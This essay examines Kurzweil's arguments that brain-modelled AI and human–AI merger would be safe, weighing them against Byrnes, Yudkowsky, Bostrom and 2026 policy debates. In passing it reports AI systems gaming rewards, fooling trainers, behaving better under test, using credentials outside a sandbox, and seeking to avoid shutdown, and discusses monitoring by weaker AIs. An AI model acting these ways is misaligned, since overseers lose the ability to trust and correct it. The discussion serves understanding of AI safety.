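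Byrnes thinks a machine probably needs curiosity to become intelligent, at least early in training. He doesn't think it needs sympathy, guilt or a sense of fairness, and his main evidence is high-functioning sociopaths. They can do science, carry out elaborate plans and answer questions about ethics correctly, but the ethics doesn't motivate them. Byrnes relies partly on people he has known, and he grants that they have some social instincts. Still, they are good evidence that a human cortex and upbringing don't guarantee kindness.

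He expects developers to take the easiest route, which is to copy the learning subsystem, add something like curiosity, and reward the machine for whatever they want done. They could give it a drive that no animal has, such as to increase a bank balance. This would work until the machine became clever enough to find unintended ways of raising the balance, such as hacking the bank. Nobody yet knows how the brain produces compassion, and developers can probably build AGI without finding out.

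In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes argues that intelligence alone would not lead a machine to good values. His example is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and video games by planning ahead. If its reward were always zero, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. He adds that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, and others that control aggression. The MuZero example shows that this type of program doesn't produce motives by itself, but it is weaker evidence about human reasoning, which nobody can yet reproduce in a program.

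Jeff Hawkins, whose theory of the cortex is close to Kurzweil's, has argued that AI copied from the cortex would be safe because the cortex has no goals. In Byrnes's paraphrase, the cortex is like a map lying on a table. Byrnes replies that "a cortex by itself was never the plan", since a useful AGI will get goals from somewhere. Kurzweil avoids Hawkins's mistake by saying openly that the machine needs a purpose. But he devotes only a few paragraphs to the part that would supply this purpose, even though the machine's safety depends most on that part.

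Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker would dispute Byrnes's starting point, because they think evolution has built a good deal of specific content into the cortex. If they are right, a detailed copy of an adult's cortex, or even a newborn's, might include some social instincts. Kurzweil can't easily use this defence, because in his theory the neocortex starts with very few patterns and runs the same algorithm everywhere.

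### One body of knowledge, two drives

Suppose a machine has to write to a customer who is behind on a bill. It has learned from millions of documents how such letters affect people. It predicts that a gentle letter would cause 1 point of distress on a ten-point scale and recover $60, while a threatening letter would cause 9 points of distress and recover $100. Its reward is

reward = money − *w* × distress

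where *w* is the number of dollars it will give up to spare the customer one point of distress.

If *w* is 10, the gentle letter scores 50 and the threatening letter scores 10, so the machine sends the gentle one. If *w* is zero, the gentle letter scores 60 and the threatening letter scores 100, so it sends the threatening one. The choice changes at *w* = 5. If *w* is negative, the machine counts the customer's distress as a gain.

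The machine's knowledge is the same in every case. Further study of human feelings would make its predictions more accurate, which would help a caring machine avoid hurting people and an uncaring one find the most effective threat. The machine may also have read what moral philosophers think *w* should be, but that is another fact about people, and it won't affect which letter the machine chooses unless the reward already favours acting on it.

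Byrnes thinks people have both positive and negative *w*. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he describes an innate drive, Sympathy Reward, that makes it pleasant to think of a friend as happy and unpleasant to think of them as suffering. Schadenfreude Reward reverses these feelings for enemies. He would leave Schadenfreude Reward out of an AGI. A machine with no old brain would lack both drives.

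### Can upbringing supply the drive?

Kurzweil's proposal for moral education rests on a true premise, that people learn a large part of their values. Those who grow up in different cultures and religions end up with different ideas of a good life, and severe neglect in childhood can do lasting damage. In *Two paths forward*, another post in his series, Byrnes agrees that a machine's early experience matters, but argues that good values come only from suitable experience combined with suitable social instincts. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving families from birth, and some of those attempts ended in terrible injuries.

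In the same post, Byrnes quotes a related argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky argued that a child's response to kind but strict parents is a product of evolution, and that a machine will respond the same way only if someone builds that response into it. He wrote, "Kindness is not sneezed into an AI by miraculous contagion". He thought unconditional niceness would be easier to program than niceness that depends on a good upbringing.

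Yudkowsky (2006) also argued more broadly, in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), that people expect an AI to share their motives because all the minds they know come from one species with one evolved design. Possible minds vary far more than human minds do, and intelligence doesn't lead them all to human goals. This argument is weaker for a machine modelled on the brain, which starts much closer to people than an arbitrary program would. But the neocortex is the wrong part to copy if the aim is to keep human motives, so the resemblance reduces the danger less than it seems to.

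David Jilk and colleagues proposed in 2017 to give a machine human-like social instincts and then raise it among people. Byrnes thinks this would probably work but might be too slow. If a brain-like program ran a thousand times faster than a person, it could get twenty years of experience in a week. But conversations with people would still happen at human speed, so thousands of hours of them would take up most of the training time, and less careful competitors would finish sooner. He suggests that videos of people might replace much of this conversation, since a machine can watch them at high speed. He also points out that a machine goes on learning after its release. It may then drop habits that its upbringing gave it but its own drives don't support, as a grown child might after moving to a distant city.

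A teacher can, however, supply rewards as well as information. If someone scores the machine's behaviour and training strengthens whatever scores well, the lessons help to form its motives, and Kurzweil's "moral education" becomes a more serious proposal. But the machine can get the same score by fooling the teacher as by behaving well, and fooling people gets easier as it understands them better.

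### Copying the instincts too

The obvious fix for Kurzweil's plan is to reverse-engineer the relevant parts of the old brain too. *Notes on technical alignment* explores this idea, but Byrnes warns against copying all human instincts, since they include bloodlust and the pursuit of status.

Even the good human instincts are hard to copy. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint by Byrnes, is about how the steering subsystem could respond to something like a friend's pain. The cortex learns the concept of a friend in pain during life, so the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent it. Evolution must therefore have connected those neurons to a feeling of distress indirectly. Byrnes has proposed a mechanism, but it is still a sketch.

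Byrnes also worries about what the copied drives would do in a machine much more powerful than a person. Sympathy alone might lead it to keep everyone permanently drugged and blissful. He hopes to prevent this with Approval Reward, the drive that makes people want those they admire to think well of them, and which grows into pride in being honest and helpful. But that pride may depend partly on the risk of being caught, which a machine that could safely deceive everyone would not face. Byrnes argues both sides without settling the question. The machine might also extend its sympathy to the wrong things, and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears or ignore people altogether.

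These differences between the machine and any human being weaken the argument from resemblance. If an AGI were like a person in every respect, its makers could predict its behavior from how people behave. But Byrnes expects it to differ in its body, its childhood and perhaps the number of its neurons, so its makers would need a detailed theory of how instincts and experience produce morality, and no such theory exists.

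The philosopher Nick Bostrom worried about partial copies of the brain in *Superintelligence* (2014). A faithful emulation of a particular person should keep that person's motives, and a system designed from first principles could have goals that its designers chose and understood. Neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a whole brain, might have neither advantage. Its builders could get it working without fully understanding it. Bostrom concluded that it might be the least safe of the three, and that research towards emulation could produce it by accident.

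Kurzweil's digital neocortex is neuromorphic in this sense. He could answer that his plan requires engineers to understand the methods they copy, but understanding how a cortex learns wouldn't tell them how a person comes to care. Bostrom's comparison is weaker today because developers train AI systems without designing most of their internal workings. A system that isn't modeled on the brain can therefore also have goals that nobody chose or understands.

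### How neuroscience could help

Other researchers think studying the brain more closely would make AI safer. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Patrick Mineault and colleagues observe that people are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that they cope with unfamiliar conditions, explore the world safely, understand what others mean and cooperate. The paper attributes these abilities to the brain's architecture and learning algorithms, and argues that AI safety researchers have made too little use of neuroscience.

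Their proposals include training AI on recordings of brain activity so that it represents the world more as people do, examining artificial networks with neuroscientists' methods, and copying how the brain senses and controls movement to make machines more robust. Most of this would help a machine perceive and understand correctly, or help people inspect it. In the debt example, better perception would improve the estimate of distress and inspection might reveal *w*, but somebody would still have to set *w*.

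Work on the brain's reward systems bears on that more directly. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses Byrnes's two-part picture, and its author proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals for different parts of the cortex. If neuroscientists could identify the signals that produce compassion, engineers would have a working example to adapt. They would be applying Kurzweil's method to the part of the brain he thought engineers could replace.

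### What language models have learned from human culture

Today's language models offer a partial test of whether a machine can pick up values from human culture. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing and can discuss ethics at length. Developers then use examples and rewards to train them to be helpful and avoid harm, so any good behaviour comes from both human culture and deliberate training.

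In 2026 Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a program away from other systems, and counted how often they used files or login credentials from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Both models had presumably read much of the same human literature, so the improvement probably came mostly from changes in how Anthropic trained them afterwards. This fits the view that a system that knows human norms still needs a lot of steering, and it also shows that steering can work.

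Developers can test for such lapses, but a model may behave better when it detects signs of a test. Developers therefore can't tell from a good score alone whether the model cares about a norm or has only learned that they care about it.

Byrnes doubts that language models' good behaviour, even if genuine, would carry over to a brain-like AGI. He argues that language models get most of their abilities by imitating human text, and that this is also why they often follow instructions sensibly. A brain-like AGI would learn mainly by pursuing rewards, so it would have less reason to act as people do. This difference has narrowed, since developers now also use a lot of reinforcement learning to train language models for long tasks.

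## Would merging people with AI keep it safe?

Kurzweil's second reason for thinking AGI would be safe is that he expects people to merge with it. They would connect their brains to AI through brain–computer interfaces, devices that pass signals between a brain and a computer, until the person and the machine were no longer clearly separate. He thinks AI would then have human values because it would be part of human beings.

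In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil's idea that merging people with AI would keep it safe is closer to a hope than a promise, and he raised several of the objections himself. Short accounts of his views often make it sound more certain.

### What he wrote in 2005

The book's chapter on danger covers genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and Kurzweil counts strong AI as part of robotics. He expected each technology to provide a defence against the one before it. Nanobots would defeat engineered viruses during the 2020s, and strong AI would later stop runaway nanobots. His list has no later technology to defend against strong AI, and he called an unfriendly AI an "even more compelling existential risk", meaning a threat to humanity's survival.

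Kurzweil also explained why his safeguards for nanotechnology wouldn't work on AI. One safeguard, the broadcast architecture, would make a self-copying machine fetch the code for each copy from a secure central server, so the server's operators could stop the copying by withholding the code. This works only if the machine isn't intelligent enough to get around the restriction. He concluded that there will be "no absolute protection against strong AI".

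Kurzweil then reported Yudkowsky's view that nobody can recall an AI once it has started to improve itself, so its makers must "get it right the first time". He didn't say how they could. He trusted an open market, where AI would develop in small steps and customers would have to accept each step. He wrote that AI comes from many separate projects and will end up throughout the economy and inside people's brains, so it "will reflect our values because it will be us".

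Kurzweil was even more guarded in a list of recommendations near the end of the chapter. To make AI more likely to respect liberty, tolerance, knowledge and diversity, he proposed promoting those values in society now. "If this sounds vague, it is," he added. He thought no purely technical strategy could work, because a greater intelligence will always find a way around measures that a lesser one devises. He expected that intelligence would eventually have no biological part, and wrote of that time only that "it is to be hoped that our values will remain influential".

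Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, saw the same dangers but wanted people to limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous. He had seen the manuscript of Kurzweil's previous book in 1998, and it alarmed him so much that he wrote "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" for *Wired* in 2000. Kurzweil accepted some narrow limits, including a ban on most self-replicating nanotechnology. But he thought that giving up whole fields would take a totalitarian government and drive the work underground to the least responsible people.

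### Can customers keep AI safe?

Markets do pass some human values on to products. An assistant that lies to its users or deletes their files will lose customers, so its maker has a reason to fix it before the next version.

But customers respond mainly to harm that they notice and suffer themselves. Suppose an AI agent saves a company $1 million a year and has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of doing $1 trillion of damage to the world. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but if the company would bear only a millionth of the loss, its expected cost is $100 a year, and it will buy the agent. Liability law could make the company pay more, but few companies could cover a trillion dollars.

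Markets also correct many mistakes only after they happen. Kurzweil wrote in the same chapter that "we cannot rely on trial-and-error approaches" to existential risks, yet step-by-step market acceptance is a kind of trial and error. Both positions can hold only if AI advances in steps small enough that people can recover from any single error. Yudkowsky thinks self-improving AI would not meet that condition. So far developers have been able to release faulty models and correct them, which supports Kurzweil's position, but those models still needed a lot of human help to produce their successors.

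Kurzweil's main precedent was the computer virus. He observed that an almost unregulated industry had kept viruses down to a nuisance, because defenders responded as quickly as attackers. But the viruses weren't intelligent, and the people fighting them were at least as clever as the people writing them. Neither would be true of a contest between people and a superhuman AI.

James Barrat, a documentary film-maker, was much more worried about competition than Kurzweil. In *Our Final Invention* (2013), he argued that companies and governments would race to build AGI first and neglect safety. On this view, the market could reward the developers who take the most risk. Barrat also argued that a self-improving AI would probably try to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it achieve whatever goal it had.

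### "Get an even smarter AI to protect you"

On the website for *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil has an imaginary interviewer ask him what anyone could do about a hostile AI that is smarter than they are. He answers, "Get an even smarter AI to protect you." The interviewer promises to remember that, so the exchange is partly a joke, but Kurzweil's serious proposals for defence follow the same reasoning.

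Using a better AI for protection is sensible against human attackers. If criminals use AI to break into a bank, the bank can use a better AI to find and close the holes first. This assumes that the bank's AI does what the bank wants. If the hostile AI has acquired goals that nobody intended, the protector might too, and because it is smarter, people would have even less chance of controlling it by Kurzweil's own 2005 rule. Anyone who knew how to build a trustworthy protector could have used that knowledge to make the first AI trustworthy. The protector would also have to be ready before the attack and stay ahead afterwards.

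Joy similarly objected that Kurzweil's planned worldwide immune system of nanobots might attack the world it was meant to defend. Kurzweil replied that people are better off with an immune system despite the risk of autoimmune disease. That is true, but the human immune system has a very long evolutionary record, which a newly designed system would lack.

A protector might not need to be smarter than the AI it watches, since spotting a dangerous plan can be easier than devising one. People could have several weaker, trusted AIs check a stronger one. They could also use AI to work on the safety problem itself. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) favours using AI for safety research, but argues that people won't solve the problem by building an expert AI researcher, having it solve alignment and only then releasing a safe AGI.

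### How his position changed

In December 2014, Kurzweil answered warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk in an essay for TIME. He wrote that films show a few people fighting over "the AI", but that in reality one or two billion people already had AI. He expected conflicts between groups that all had it, and took comfort from the long decline in violence. He considered better government and social institutions the most important safeguard. He also suggested giving each AI program a clear mission and using encryption to prevent unauthorised use.

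Spreading AI widely helps more against a tyrant who wants to monopolise it than against a system that nobody controls. *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay on the Future of Life Institute's website, mocks people for discussing who will "use" a superintelligence "as if it were a microwave".

Kurzweil's model for AI rules was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on guidelines for genetic engineering. In 2017 he attended an AI conference at the same place. Later that year, in a conversation the Council on Foreign Relations published as *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, he said that AI was "not an alien invasion of intelligent machines from Mars" and that slowing it down was the wrong approach. He told Fortune (2017) that AI could be an existential risk, but that history gave grounds for optimism.

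A Senate staff member at the Council on Foreign Relations event asked about the hostility that AI picks up from the Internet. Kurzweil agreed that AI learns people's biases and said researchers were working to remove them. He hoped machines could become less biased than the people they learn from. That is a good aim, but it means that AI shouldn't simply reflect people as they are, and that someone has to decide which human values it should keep.

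In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Kurzweil declined to sign. He objected that the criterion was too vague, that those who paused might fall behind those who didn't, and that AI was too useful in medicine and other fields to halt. He thought more specific measures could deal with the safety concerns.

*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) pays more attention to how AI might go wrong. A review from the Cato Institute lists three dangers from its chapter on peril. People may misuse an AI that works as they intend. Programmers may give it instructions that don't match their real aims, which is called outer misalignment. Or the AI may learn harmful ways of reaching its goal, which is called inner misalignment. The reviewer shares Kurzweil's general preference for letting people innovate without asking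 permission, but worries that it may be naive when applied to AI, partly because governments may use AI against their own citizens.

Kurzweil (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, adapted from the book, admits that people won't understand most of a superintelligent AI's decisions even if it explains them. He also accepts that military powers have strong reasons to race and may neglect safety as a result. He recommends research on "eliciting latent knowledge", which tries to make an AI report everything relevant it knows instead of what it thinks people want to hear. This is a change from 2005, when he thought no purely technical strategy could work. He repeats the market argument but now calls it "one hopeful argument", and he qualifies his claim that AI will be us with "in an important sense".

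Kurzweil was less cautious about the AI companies, saying in remarks reported by PC Gamer that all the major ones were putting more effort into safety than into new advances. The reporter flatly disbelieved him, and Kurzweil gave no figures in those remarks to support the claim.

Kurzweil was still using the comparison with Mars in *Fortune*'s *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (November 2026), where he says of AI, "It did not come from Mars. We created that." AI's human origin doesn't show that it is safe, since people also created computer viruses and nuclear weapons. *Fortune* lists him as an adviser to Subsense, a company that develops brain–computer interfaces, so he has a professional as well as a philosophical interest in merging people with AI.

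### The years before the merger

Kurzweil expects AGI to arrive years before people merge with it. When a questioner at the Council on Foreign Relations supposed that nanobots would link brains to the cloud by 2030, he corrected the date to 2035, six years after he expects AGI. He also says the price of computing halves every year. At that rate, the same money would buy 64 times as much computing at the end of those six years as at the start.

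This problem was smaller in Kurzweil's original timetable. In 2005 he expected people to have software running in their brains in the 2020s, before human-level AI arrived. He later moved this to the 2030s but kept 2029 as his date for AGI. That put the merger after AGI, but his safety argument needed it to come before AGI or at about the same time.

The gap may get longer. Kurzweil told Science Friday in 2024 that AI would probably pass the Turing test before 2029. Lifeboat Foundation's *Ray Kurzweil Predicts AI Will Change Humanity Completely by 2030* (2026) reports that he increasingly sees his 2029 date for AGI as conservative.

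Brain–computer interfaces are still far from what he describes. They mainly restore abilities that people have lost, and none gives a person extra neocortex. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues reported on a man with ALS, a disease that had made his speech very hard to understand. They placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech, and a computer turned his attempts to speak into text with about 97% of the words correct. Neuralink, a company co-founded by Musk, uses about a thousand electrodes to let paralysed people move a cursor by thinking. The human neocortex has about 16 billion neurons by recent counts, roughly half Kurzweil's figure, so Neuralink's implant has about one electrode for every 16 million neurons. Other implants send signals inwards to provide hearing or control the symptoms of Parkinson's disease.

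Kurzweil could reply that the merger has already begun. He calls smartphones "brain extenders" and thinks it hardly matters whether a device is inside or outside the head. This argument works well for a phone that translates a menu, but less well for an AI agent that carries out a long task on its own, because being close to its owner doesn't give the agent the owner's values. The owner has to rely on instructions, training and supervision, as with any other AI.

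### Who would be in charge by 2045?

By Kurzweil's figures, the biological part of a merged person would be tiny by the mid-2040s. He expects $1,000 to buy ten billion times the brain's computing power by then, so someone who spent that much would do only one ten-billionth of their processing in the brain. His recent forecasts are lower. In an interview with TWiT, a podcast network, he said he expected people to become "a million times smarter" by around 2045, which by similar reasoning would leave the brain doing about a millionth of the processing.

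Kurzweil expects human thinking to be largely nonbiological by the late 2030s, and in *The Promise and Peril of AI* he himself asks where human decision-making will be then. He argues from this that "human control" is too unclear an idea to rely on, and that people should work on making AI safe and aligned instead. But if merging with AI makes human control unclear, it can't also guarantee that human values will continue to guide decisions.

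The biological brain might direct a much larger digital extension by supplying its drives, as the smaller old brain does for the neocortex. But evolution built the connections that make the neocortex serve the old brain. Engineers would have to build new ones between the person and the machine, and make sure they still worked after the machine had grown a millionfold. They would therefore still have to solve the alignment problem.

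If people failed to guide the AI they merged with, it could influence them instead. The machine would produce most of a person's thoughts, and the person might mistake its conclusions for their own. Kurzweil warned in 2005 that hackers or governments might use nanobots to "even control thoughts and actions". A hostile AI could use nanobots the same way, so a brain connection could make people more vulnerable as well as more capable.

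Even a perfect merger would preserve people's disagreements and cruelty along with their kindness. Kurzweil admitted in 2005 that people seem to have no consensus on what human values should be. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asks in Fortune whose values AI should follow if different parts of humanity disagree.

Susan Schneider, a philosopher who studies AI and the mind, doubts that the person would survive the merger. In a passage *Fortune* reprints, she argues that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you", and that people might end their lives through enhancement without knowing it. In 2000, Joy similarly doubted that people who moved into their technology would still be themselves, or even human.

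Kurzweil answers that humans are defined by changing themselves. In 2005 he also counted as human any machine intelligence that came from human civilisation. That definition is so broad that human civilisation would continue even if machines had replaced every living person, so it can't reassure anyone who wants to know whether they will survive. But Schneider's objection doesn't show that the result of merging would be dangerous to others, because someone's successor could be a different person and still be kind.

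### The argument over pace in 2026

Some people who build AI no longer trust competition to set a safe pace. Gilman (2026) describes in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* how Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction this decade above 10%. Another colleague, Samuel Marks, said that competitive pressure keeps developers building. Gilman agreed with a critic that Hubinger's estimate had little support. But Marks experiences the competitive pressure directly, and his account of it is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's confidence in the market.

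Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown the same month, with support from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading labs and let the government block risky training. Labs would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait would apply when AI begins to speed up its own development, which is when Kurzweil's small, correctable steps are most likely to fail.

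David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (*AI leaders beg*, Axios, December 2026). The term describes companies bending regulation to their own advantage, for example to keep out smaller rivals. Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (*Trump warns against robust regulations*, Bloomberg, November 2026).

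Kurzweil doesn't fully take either side in his writings. He rejected the 2023 pause and fears that restrained developers will fall behind, but Amodei also opposes a general pause. In 2005 Kurzweil accepted safety regulation and wrote that "well-defined and targeted temporary moratoriums" might sometimes be necessary. The Asilomar guidelines he often praises followed a ten-month moratorium on some genetic experiments, several times as long as the wait Amodei suggests. A few waits of 60 to 90 days wouldn't cover the six years between AGI and Kurzweil's brain implants, but they would give testers time to find dangerous faults before a model helped build its successor.
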